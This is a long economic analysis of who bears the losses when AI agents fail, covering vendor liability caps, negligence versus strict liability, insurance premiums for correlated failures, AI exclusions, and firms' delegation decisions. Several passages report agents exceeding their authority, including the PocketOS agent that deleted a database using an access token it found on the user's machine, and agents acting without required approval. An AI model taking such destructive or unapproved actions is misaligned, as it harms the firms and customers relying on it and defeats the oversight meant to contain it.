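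One remedy in the paper is to give the worker part of the institution's benefit, which helps with some workers and backfires with others. Where the institution can observe checking, rewarding it directly makes more workers check. But employers can usually observe only time spent or checklists completed, and reviewers miss rare errors even when they are trying to catch them.

The evidence for the model is limited so far. Huang and colleagues fit it to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. With AI help, the clinician took about a third less time but got 15 cases right, down from 17 alone. The model predicts this pattern, but the two-case difference could easily be chance, and the researchers present the exercise only as a way to estimate the model's parameters.

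The conflict is probably sharper for severe failures than in their example, where the institution's stake in success is less than twice the worker's. A $1 million loss is ten times what the manager can lose.

### What vendors agree to pay

The firm could try to recover its loss from the agent's vendor, but standard contracts let it claim very little. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits, revenue and data. The limit doesn't apply to Anthropic's promise to defend customers against claims that its service infringes someone's intellectual property, but that promise covers no other third-party claims. The customer is responsible for deciding where a person should review the output.

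The services agreement that OpenAI issued in May 2025 has a similar 12-month cap, with an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf, for any purchases, and for oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents, dates these new responsibilities to 30 September 2026.

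Suppose the firm pays its vendor $20 a run, or $40,000 a year. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees, the firm could recover at most 4% of a $1 million loss. It may recover nothing if the loss consists of deleted data and the business lost as a result.

The cap also weakens the vendor's reason to make the agent safer. Halving the risk of severe failure would save the firm $50 a run but cut the vendor's expected liability by at most $2. Competition could still push the vendor to reduce the risk if customers could tell that the agent was safer, but few customers can measure a risk of 1 in 10,000.

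But there is a good argument for leaving much of the loss with the customer, who decides what the agent can reach and whether the backups work. If the vendor had to pay the full $1 million, the customer would have little reason to spend $30 a run on a backup that prevents $95 of expected loss. The customer is the right party to bear losses that better containment would have prevented, but not those that only a better model would have prevented, and a cap based on fees doesn't distinguish between them.

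Such caps are also common in other software contracts. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites data showing that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, compared with 81% of online software vendors generally. Only 38% of AI vendors cap the customer's liability, compared with 44% of online software vendors. In a 2026 benchmark of online software contracts by Common Paper, a contract-software company, 96% set the cap equal to the fees. Agents have changed the size of the potential loss more than they have changed the cap. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), if an agent wrongly authorises a supplier payment or misprices a product, disclaimers by the agent's supplier often leave the customer with the loss, even when the customer configured the agent correctly.

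Three companies are often involved: the one that deploys the agent, the vendor that built it, and the developer of the underlying model. Under OpenAI's agreement, a vendor that builds an application on its models must cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider sues over that application. Some vendors pass the same risk on to their customers. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* quotes terms from Docker, a software company, that disclaim liability for anything an agent does, foreseeable or not, and require the customer to defend Docker against outsiders' claims. Where every contract in the chain has such a term, the deploying company ends up paying, whichever of the three the victim sues.

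A larger customer may be able to negotiate better terms. Terms.Law describes vendors that cover some losses from false output, or even all outsiders' claims over a model's output, provided the customer uses the agent within agreed restrictions. This is closer to the arrangement that economic analysis supports, because both sides have something to lose.

### When the victim never signed a contract

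A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract. The firm's customers, or strangers whose data its agent exposes, can still sue anyone the law makes responsible.

PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* recounts the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline had to honour a discount that its customer-service chatbot had invented. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The damages were only about C$650, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. Still, the same reasoning would seem to make a company liable for an agent that issues refunds itself.

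US state law also limits a firm's ability to avoid responsibility by saying that its agent acted on its own. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. A firm therefore can't cancel its agent's bad purchase merely because nobody approved it. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, or that something else caused the harm.

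Victims are also suing the companies that make AI systems. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that a vendor's screening software discriminated against them. In May 2025, a federal court let the case proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide (Sneider, 2026, *AI Vendor Contract Negotiation*), but it hasn't found that Workday discriminated. Wolf River Electric, the solar company that sued Google over false statements in its AI search results, wants at least $110 million, according to PYMNTS. Its claim doesn't depend on having bought anything from Google, so a liability cap based on fees would be no defence.

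### Should the developer or the operator pay?

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies the effects of making either the AI's developer or its operator legally liable. In the model, an operator, such as a doctor or lawyer, chooses between a safe option worth nothing and a risky one worth *V*. With probability *q*, the risky option causes harm *H* to someone else and damages the operator's reputation. An AI system recommends one of the two options. Its recommendation is reliable with probability *ρ* and otherwise no better than a coin toss. The operator can pay to check the recommendation, which exposes an unreliable one with probability *m*.

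An operator who follows the AI without checking does harm with probability

*q* × (1 − *ρ*) ÷ 2

Checking multiplies the chance of harm by 1 − *m*. If *q* is 30%, *m* is 80% and the AI is reliable half the time, checking lowers the chance of harm from 7.5% to 1.5%.

When the operator is liable, they bear all the losses from a bad decision, so they check the AI's recommendations exactly when checking is worthwhile. With the paper's illustrative figures, the operator ignores an AI that is reliable less than about 14% of the time, checks one that is reliable between 14% and 89% of the time, and trusts one that is more reliable than that. When the developer is liable, the same operator follows every favourable recommendation without checking, because they risk only their reputation.

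Operator liability has a different weakness. A developer that isn't liable invests nothing in accuracy, because customers in the model can't see how much it has invested and so won't pay extra. A liable developer whose customers don't check keeps investing until one more unit of accuracy costs *qH*/2, the liability it avoids.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be better than developer liability only if it leads to checking that is worth its cost. Once the AI is accurate enough to need no checking, developer liability is better. With their illustrative figures, the switch comes when the technology is reliable about 65% of the time before the developer invests anything further.

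This result depends on customers being unable to see how accurate an agent is. If they could, a developer could charge more for a safer product, and operator liability would lead operators to check the right amount and developers to invest the right amount in accuracy. That is another reason to publish failure rates. The model also assumes that the harm has a fixed size, so operators cannot limit it with backups or narrow permissions. Including those measures would strengthen the case for making the operator bear at least part of the loss, even when the agent is very accurate.

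A compromise is to make the developer pay only if the operator checked. De Chiara and colleagues find that this leads to too much checking, some of it done only to shift liability to the developer. A firm might pay for a reviewer to sign off on every run even when the review almost never catches anything.

### Negligence and strict liability

Who pays also depends on whether the law requires fault. Under *negligence*, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

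In economic terms, care is reasonable if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is also the test for whether a check is worth buying. Suppose the $1 million loss falls entirely on the firm's customers. A $20 check that prevents $80 of expected loss is reasonable, and the firm has a reason to buy it under either rule.

The firm delegates more under negligence than under strict liability. Even with the check, each run carries an expected loss of $20, which the firm pays under strict liability and its customers bear under negligence. Suppose the agent saves only $30 a run on another job with the same risk and the same check. Under negligence, the firm gains $10 a run after paying for the check, so it delegates, even though the firm and its customers together lose $10. Under strict liability, the firm would bear that $10 loss itself, so it would not delegate.

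Under a negligence rule, a court must also decide what counts as reasonable care in using an agent, but there are few reliable figures on how many failures each kind of check catches. A victim may find it hard to prove fault when even the system's owner can't fully trace what it did.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective software and AI systems by treating them as products. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must still prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, although a court may presume either when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Companies can't avoid this liability by contract.

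The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but excludes property and data used only for work, so neither the firm in the running example nor PocketOS could use it to claim for a deleted business database. As De Chiara and colleagues point out, the EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have introduced a presumption of fault for operators. An individual in Europe may therefore find it easier to win a claim against the maker of a defective agent than against the company that used it carelessly.

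### Firms that cannot pay

Every liability rule depends on the party at fault having the money to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a company without enough money to cover a loss has no financial reason to prevent the part that exceeds its assets.

Suppose a severe failure costs the firm's customers $3 million, and the firm is worth $1.2 million. If everyone's losses are counted, the break-even probability of failure is 1 in 15,000, so an agent with a risk of 1 in 10,000 is too dangerous to use unchecked. But the firm can lose only $1.2 million, so its own break-even probability is 1 in 6,000, and it delegates.

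Now add a check that costs $110 a run and catches 80% of severe failures. The table shows the average gain per run, for a risk-neutral firm:

| Choice | Firm, strict liability | Firm, negligence | Firm and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate unchecked | $80 | $80 | −$100 |
| Delegate with the check | $66 | $90 | $30 |

Under strict liability the firm skips the check, because any failure that got past it would still bankrupt the firm. Under negligence the firm buys the check, because doing so frees it from liability. Shavell found that limited assets weaken the incentive to take care under both rules, but less so under negligence. If the firm were worth only $1 million, then under either rule unchecked delegation would bring it $100 a run and it would skip the check.

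The firm has even less incentive to contain a loss. A limit that halved the customers' loss to $1.5 million would be worth $150 a run to them but nothing to the firm, which under strict liability would lose all of its $1.2 million either way.

One remedy is to make someone with more money responsible for the harm that users can't pay for. De Chiara and colleagues cite Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier (2005), who found that it may be desirable to make a product's manufacturer pay this remainder. For agents, the responsible party would usually be the model developer or a large vendor. Regulators can also set safety requirements in advance, or make firms carry insurance before they delegate dangerous tasks.

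### When blame makes managers too cautious

Some people who decide whether to use agents bear too large a share of the loss compared with their share of the savings. Suppose a firm's staff cause a $1 million loss once in every 20,000 jobs, and a new agent would cause one only once in every 40,000. Delegating would save $200 a job and reduce the expected loss by $25, for a total gain of $225 a job, or $450,000 a year at 2,000 jobs. But the manager gets credit for only a hundredth of the $200 saving, bears a tenth of the loss when the agent fails, and bears none of it when an employee does. If she delegates, she expects to gain $2 a job and lose $2.50, so she keeps the work with employees.

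A manager who declines to use an agent has good reason to, even if the agent would prevent some losses. People are used to employees' mistakes and blame the employee, but they blame a new agent's failure on whoever approved it. The manager also gets no thanks for the losses an agent prevents, because the people who would have suffered them don't know who they are.

De Chiara and colleagues find a similar effect in their model. An operator with a valuable reputation may refuse to use an AI system if the developer is liable for harm, but use it if the operator is liable. When the developer pays, the operator expects to have too little reason to check for errors, and an unchecked error would still ruin the operator's reputation.

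Direct evidence of excessive caution is harder to find. PYMNTS reports that Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, told the Financial Times that legal liabilities had held back broader AI use at larger companies. He has a commercial interest in the claim, and some in the industry see such warnings as part of a campaign to sell insurance. Even if he is right, that doesn't show those companies are too cautious, because some of the tasks they refuse to delegate may be too risky.

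Both distortions can exist in the same company. An analyst may let an agent finish a report unchecked in order to leave work earlier, while an executive refuses to approve an agent that would be safer than the current staff.

A firm can reduce both problems by charging for risk when a manager delegates, instead of assigning blame after a loss. It could credit her department with the $200 saving on each run and charge it $100 for the expected loss, or $20 if she uses a check that catches 80% of severe failures. It would also charge for expected losses on work that stays with employees. She would then have a reason to buy the $20 check and choose the safer agent, even if she left before anything went wrong. The charges would be only as accurate as the firm's estimate of *p*, and the manager would have an incentive to argue that the estimate was too high.

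## What does insurance charge for severe losses, and what does it refuse to cover?

A firm that charges its managers for expected losses still has to pay $1 million when its agent causes a severe failure. Insurance replaces that rare bill with a yearly premium. Whether this helps depends on how far the premium exceeds the expected loss and whether the policy covers the kinds of mistakes agents make.

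### What goes into a premium

An insurer's premiums have to cover expected claims, expenses and a return to investors on the capital it holds for bad years. If the insurer doesn't know the risk well, it charges extra for that too. The part of the premium above expected claims is called the *loading*.

In the running example, the expected loss is $200,000 a year and the saving is $400,000. A premium equal to the expected loss, with no loading, would replace the firm's gamble with a certain gain of $200,000. At twice the expected loss, the premium would equal the saving, and the firm would gain nothing by delegating.

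Catastrophe bonds give a rough idea of what investors charge for rare disasters. Buyers earn extra interest but lose money if a specified disaster occurs, such as a hurricane of a stated strength hitting Florida. That extra interest has often been about two to four times the expected loss, and the multiple tends to be highest for the rarest events. At three times the expected loss, the firm's premium would be $600,000, far more than the firm saves.

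This benchmark is harsh because a hurricane damages thousands of properties at once. A single deleted database is more like a house fire, a risk that an insurer can pool with many others. The price of insuring agents depends heavily on whether their failures are more like hurricanes or house fires.

### Why correlated losses cost more to insure

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like this one. Together they make 2 million runs a year, so the insurer expects 200 severe losses, costing $200 million. If the losses are independent, the number varies little from year to year. The standard deviation is the square root of 200, or about 14, and even in a 1-in-200 year the insurer would face only about 237 losses.

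European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200 year. Here that means $37 million beyond the expected claims, or $37,000 per firm. If investors want a 10% annual return on this capital, each premium rises by $3,700. An insurer with only one such customer would have to be able to cover two losses in a year, and by the same calculation the premium would rise by $180,000.

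Suppose every firm's agent runs on the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that makes all of them fail at once. Ordinary failures cause 190 losses a year and the shared fault adds an average of 10, so the average stays at 200. In a year with the fault, there are about 1,190 losses. The insurer therefore needs $990 million beyond the expected claims, which adds $99,000 to each premium.

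The table assumes that expenses take a quarter of the premium:

| Per firm, per year | Independent losses | Shared fault possible |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of capital | $3,700 | $99,000 |
| Expenses | $67,900 | $99,700 |
| Premium | $271,600 | $398,700 |
| What is left of the $400,000 saving | $128,400 | $1,300 |

The average loss is the same in both columns, but the possibility of a shared fault eliminates almost all of the firm's remaining gain. Signing up more firms that use the same model would not lower the second premium.

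Assuming that all 1,000 firms fail together is extreme, because they give their agents different permissions and keep different backups. A fault that ruins one firm may barely affect another. If only a fifth of the firms lost money in a fault year, the premium would be about $293,000.

Doubt about the failure rate has a similar effect. Suppose there is an 80% chance that these agents' risk is 1 in 40,000 and a 20% chance that it is 1 in 2,500. The average is still 200 losses a year, but the insurer will see either about 50 or about 800. A risk-neutral firm making a single decision can ignore this doubt, but an insurer that has underestimated the risk has underpriced all 1,000 policies. The same method gives a premium of about $354,000.

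There is considerable doubt about whether insurers can price the risks of AI agents. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li writes that pricing is difficult because agents leave little record of what they did and don't behave the same way every time. An analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that insurers can't evaluate the most advanced models and have to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

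Many firms should not buy insurance at these prices. If losses are independent, the premium is $136 a run. Under the logarithmic rule, carrying the risk is equivalent to a cost of $215 a run for the firm worth $1.2 million, so it should buy insurance, which turns a job it should refuse into one worth $64 a run. The equivalent cost is $139 for a firm worth $2 million, which gains only $3 a run by insuring, and $105 for a firm worth $10 million, which should carry the risk itself.

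### What standard policies exclude

Most businesses have insurance that might cover an AI agent's mistake. General liability policies pay for injury to other people and damage to their property. Separate policies cover professional errors, cyberattacks and claims against directors.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording for American insurers. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which Jergler (2026) describes in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*:

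| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a trained system able "to create content or responses", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition appears broad enough to include the language model inside an agent.

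These forms make little difference to a firm whose agent deletes the firm's own database, since general liability insurance is for harm to others. They matter much more when an agent injures someone by sending a machine the wrong instruction.

The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further by excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI from certain specialist policies. CSIS argues that a firm could lose its cover merely because a claimant mentions AI in a lawsuit. The exclusion also applies to claims over what a company tells investors about its AI, according to *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026), an account of a study by the research organisation RAND.

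More than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. CSIS cites a report by The Information that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", gives an approval rate of just over 41% and a refusal rate below 1%. Filings still awaiting a decision could explain part of the difference between the approval rates.

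A filing lets an insurer exclude AI, but the insurer might not do so. AIG has that option but told CSIS's sources it had no current plans to use it. RAND found no data on how many insurers have adopted the ISO forms. The evidence therefore shows that insurers are preparing to withdraw cover, but not how many customers have already lost it.

### Policies that don't mention AI

RAND found that the largest group of insurers neither explicitly include nor explicitly exclude AI losses, a practice the industry calls *silent cover*. Customers with silent cover may still be paid, but a dispute is more likely.

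Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are less worried, arguing in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that many existing policies already cover AI liability and that explicit AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did. But a firm deciding whether to delegate needs to know beforehand whether its insurer will pay. If the policy doesn't mention AI, a court may not settle that until years after the loss, though this silent cover is still better for the customer than an exclusion.

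Many firms seem to assume that their current insurance covers generative AI risks. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, surveyed 600 people who influence their companies' insurance decisions, 100 in each of six countries. The survey was for the Geneva Association, whose members are the heads of insurance companies. More than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed they were covered.

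Insurers wrote cyber policies with outside attackers in mind, so it is unclear whether those policies cover an AI agent's mistakes. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the insurers reviewing their wording after the July 2026 break-ins. One question is whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker. Another is how a policy defines a "user". CSIS warns that if the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does.

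Such definitions matter in cases like PocketOS, where an agent deleted the database using a valid access token it had found on the user's machine. An insurer could argue that the valid token made the deletion authorised, but the customer could object that nobody had approved it.

Some insurers cover AI losses under a cyber policy but set a separate, much lower limit for them. A $5 million policy with a $100,000 limit for AI would pay only a tenth of a $1 million loss caused by AI.

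A firm may also have to work out which of its policies applies. The insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM describe four kinds of AI loss, including a data breach and an outage at an AI provider, and say that each involves different policies. Hinton (2026) says in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the two companies don't specify which ones.

Jia and colleagues reproduce a chart, based on work by the broker Aon, that shows whether eight types of business insurance cover 14 AI risks. It marks about 80% of the 112 combinations as excluded. This figure overstates the gap, because a firm needs only one policy to cover each risk, and theft insurance isn't meant to cover discrimination claims. But some of the risks aren't covered by any of the eight types.

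### Specialist policies

A few companies sell insurance written for AI. Most of the details below come from CSIS. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes the newest product.

| Provider | What leads to a payment | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | The AI performs below an agreed level | Not given |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output or regulatory violations | $25 million |
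| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Covered losses from agents that meet its own standard | $50 million |
| Testudo | Legal claims over a firm's use of generative AI | Not given |
| Cowbell, from January 2027 | An "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority | Not given |

Neither account gives prices, so a firm would need a quote before it could compare a premium with its expected loss.

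The *trigger*, the event that leads to a payment, matters as much as the limit. Suppose a performance policy pays if an agent completes fewer than 95% of its runs. If the agent completes 97% but loses $1 million on one run, the policy pays nothing. Such a trigger protects well against frequent failures but poorly against rare, severe ones. Munich Re also insures other AI losses, including privacy violations and harmful content, according to Hinton.

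A policy triggered by lawsuits has a different gap: it pays nothing if the agent wipes only the firm's own records.

Cowbell's trigger fits the running example best. It includes cases where an agent acts without required approval. The policy can cover money the firm fails to recover after a wrong payment, the cost of restoring operations, and usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop. It is less clear whether the policy would cover the loss of customers who leave for good.

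Companies that use someone else's AI model find it hardest to get cover. AXA XL's AI extension to its cyber insurance, for example, is for companies that develop or run their own generative models and excludes those that use a service such as ChatGPT. An insurer can examine a model that its customer controls, but most firms that delegate work to agents use someone else's.

The coverage limits are ample for a $1 million loss but small compared with the losses the largest companies can face. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to a copyright settlement of $1.5 billion, five times that amount, and is paying it from its own funds.

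### How much cover do firms want?

More than 90% of the people Jia and colleagues surveyed wanted insurance for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Jia and colleagues call this willingness surprisingly high and advise caution in interpreting it. Everyone in the sample already used generative AI and had recently bought insurance, and their answers did not commit them to paying.

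Even taken literally, the answers imply small sums. If the firm in the example pays $50,000 a year for all its insurance, a 20% increase adds $10,000 in premium, while the expected loss is $200,000 a year. The increase would cover the expected loss only if the firm first limited the damage. With the backup that cuts a severe loss to $50,000, the expected loss falls to $10,000 a year, which the increase would just cover, before any charge for the insurer's expenses and profit.

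*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in silent cover, mostly in cyber, directors', general liability and technology policies, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Because silent cover neither explicitly includes nor excludes a risk, insurers may be carrying one they have never charged for.

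The report also contains a $100 billion loss scenario, which Rosanes notes is not a forecast. To reach that total, 100,000 firms would each have to lose $1 million. Munich Re estimates that the global cyber insurance market was worth about $15 billion in 2025, so the loss would be nearly seven times the size of the market. The scenario is useful for testing whether insurers could survive a very bad year, but not for estimating how likely such a year is.

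AIUC, which produced the report, certifies and insures agents, so it gains if companies believe their existing policies are inadequate. The report's 37 co-authors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers and brokers, many of whom also have a stake in how the market develops. RAND's reading of insurers' filings supports the claim that silent cover is common, though a RAND researcher also co-authored the report. The 90% figure is harder to confirm because insurers don't record which customers use agents.

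Trout and colleagues think explicit AI cover with limits in the billions is possible by 2030 if the industry cooperates on incident data, standards, pricing and monitoring. Such limits would be at least 20 times the largest specialist limit in the table.

### Does insurance make agents safer?

Insurance can make a firm less careful. Suppose the firm buys full cover and the insurer can't see whether it checks its agent's work. The $20 check that prevents $80 of expected loss now saves the insurer $80 and the firm nothing, so the firm drops it. Economists call this *moral hazard*. The insurer anticipates it and charges for the full $100 of expected loss. Before loading, the firm's gain from delegating falls from $160 a run to $100 because the insurer can't verify that the firm checks.

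One remedy is a *deductible*, the part of each loss that the customer pays. If the firm pays the first $250,000, the check saves it $20 a run, which is what the check costs. A larger deductible would make the check worth buying, but would leave a small firm with much of the risk it wanted to insure. The insurer can instead verify that the firm runs the check and lower the premium.

*Adverse selection* is a different problem, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose four-fifths of the 1,000 firms have an expected loss of $50,000 a year and the rest have an expected loss of $800,000. If the insurer charges the average, $200,000, the safer firms will leave, because even a safer firm worth only $1.2 million would value the cover at about $108,000. The insurer then has to charge the riskier firms $800,000, which is twice what they save by delegating, so nobody buys.

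Jia and colleagues found signs of adverse selection, since demand for insurance was higher among firms that used generative AI often or had experienced severe failures. But adverse selection requires customers to know their own risk, and few firms can tell an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 40,000 from one with a rate of 1 in 2,500. Firms do know whether their backups work and what their agents can access, so insurers most need to verify those facts.

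Insurers have reduced risks by inspecting them. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold inspections together with its policies. Boiler explosions later became much rarer, though better materials and engineering codes also contributed. Fire insurers founded the American association that drafts model fire codes in 1896, and state and local governments turned many of those codes into law.

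*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), by Cristian Trout of AIUC, gives further examples. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers also estimated that a serious nuclear incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved far closer to the actual rate than a government estimate of once in 20,000. The nuclear case shows that insurers can price a rare disaster sensibly with little data. The injury figures are weaker evidence, because factories changed in many other ways over those two decades.

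Cyber insurance has a worse record. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By reimbursing customers for ransoms, insurers may also have helped finance the criminals. Trout replies that cyber insurers have since begun to scan customers' systems continuously and require specific protections, such as a second login step. But he accepts that some used lawyers to keep investigators' findings from customers, because a written finding could become evidence of negligence. Withholding the findings reduces what the insurer pays but makes the next attack more likely to succeed.

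The contrast suggests that insurance improves safety mainly where the insurer can see the hazard and knows how to reduce it. An inspector could find a corroded boiler plate, but cyber insurers long relied on questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. The newer requirements cyber insurers set may not work for AI. Erin Kenneally, who sells evidence on AI risk to insurers, told Hinton that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 92% of the AI incidents she studied.

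An insurer could inspect an agent's containment much more easily than it could measure the agent's failure rate. An inspector could confirm that the agent has no permission to delete live data and that the backups restore. Xu and colleagues propose pricing each episode of an agent's work separately, according to the customer, the task and the recorded steps. A firm would then pay more to insure an episode that could move money than one that only read documents.

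AIUC already insures only agents certified to its AIUC-1 standard, and outside evaluators test them every quarter. AIUC loses money if dangerous agents pass, so it has a reason to make the standard strict. But it also needs customers, who may prefer a rival with an easier test, and that kind of competition weakened cyber insurance.

Trout argues more broadly, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), that insurance does the most good where companies were taking too little care to begin with. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from the lower risk to every house. Similarly, an insurer with 1,000 customers on one model would save $100 million a year if the vendor halved the risk of severe failure, so it has far more reason than any single customer to press the vendor for that improvement.

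Compulsory insurance could also help with firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes it for some uses of AI, together with strict liability for some harms. Under strict liability but without insurance, the firm worth $1.2 million whose failures would cost customers $3 million skips a $110 check. If it had to insure against the full harm, its premium without the check would be at least $300 a run, more than it saves by delegating the task. With the check, the expected loss is $60 a run and the premium, including the insurer's expenses, is $80. The firm still gains $10 a run after paying for both, so it buys the check, provided the insurer can verify that the check is used.

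### Mutuals and government backstops

Private insurers may be unwilling to cover the largest correlated losses. Trout proposes that AI developers form a *mutual*, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Each member would pay for the others' disasters, so each would have a reason to monitor the others' safety. American nuclear operators already insure some of their risks this way.

A mutual insurer owned by half a dozen AI developers would spread losses poorly, because one catastrophe could exhaust its funds. Trout agrees that pooling works badly for such risks and expects most of the benefit to come from monitoring. But the members would be fierce competitors, and they might not want to open their systems to an insurer that their rivals partly own.

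Governments have supported insurance markets before when insurers withdrew. The United States has supported insurance for nuclear accidents since 1957 and for terrorism since 2002, and Britain set up a terrorism reinsurance pool in 1993. CSIS prefers the nuclear arrangement, in which private insurance pays first, the industry shares the next layer of losses, and the government provides a backstop beyond both. Trout and colleagues outline an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

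A backstop can make insurance much cheaper even if its expected payments are small. Suppose one pays everything above $500 million a year for the 1,000 firms in the example. In a year with the shared fault, it pays $690 million of the $1.19 billion. Its payments average only $6,900 per firm per year, but the insurer needs much less capital, and each premium falls from $398,700 to about $298,000.

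It also has to be clear when the backstop applies. CSIS cites the drug company Merck, whose insurers said a war exclusion applied to roughly $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack. That dispute wasn't settled until January 2024. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies, whereas a nuclear accident happens at a known plant. Investigators would have to separate the losses caused by the model from those caused by the companies' own settings. CSIS recommends that licensed outside bodies verify AI systems, an idea that Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS paper, developed.

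Government support can itself create moral hazard. Trout and colleagues warn that the American terrorism programme works as a subsidy in practice. For AI agents, a free government backstop would also weaken a useful price signal. An insurer that bears its own catastrophic losses has a reason to charge less to a firm whose agent runs on an uncommon model, because that firm's losses are likely to fall in different years from other firms' losses. If the government pays for the years when all the firms fail together, the insurer loses most of its reason to offer that discount.

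## Where do firms draw the line in practice?

Insurance leaves most firms with at least part of the risk, so they have to decide which jobs an agent may do alone. A firm's *delegation line* is the rule that separates those jobs from the ones that need a person. Evidence about this line comes from surveys of managers and from usage data, which show what people actually do.

### Using AI and letting it act alone

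Official surveys mostly ask about AI in general, and their results can change a lot with the wording. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees said yes that September. It then began asking about AI use in any business function. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) shows that about 30% of these firms said yes by February 2026 and about 40% by October. Among US employers of all sizes, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

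The Federal Reserve (2026) compared three American surveys that put AI adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%, depending on who answered and how the researchers weighted the answers. European figures vary as widely. The EU's statistics agency found that 20% of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues report about 70% in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*. Their survey of around 6,000 firms counted even experimental use, and only 7% of the firms called their use significant.

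Most of these surveys count a firm with a chatbot on its website the same as one whose agent pays suppliers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring autonomy, using extra questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and January 2026. Among American firms that used AI, two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, not to take tasks over.

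DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a British government telephone survey of 3,500 firms between February and May 2025, found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agents, which is about 1% of all firms. Large companies have moved quickly since. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey, a consulting firm, ran this survey online in May and June 2026 and received 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The shares in any single department were much lower, at 12% in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. "Scaling" describes how widely a firm uses agents, not how much they may do without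 asking.

Companies that sell agents report higher numbers. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) describes a survey of 500 senior executives by CrewAI, whose software helps firms build agents. 65% said their organisations already used agents, and all 500 planned to use them more this year. A sample with unanimous plans to expand use is unlikely to be representative of businesses in general. The survey also found that 81% described adoption as fully scaled or expanding. That exceeds the share already using agents, so the two percentages must refer to different groups or rely on a very loose definition of adoption.

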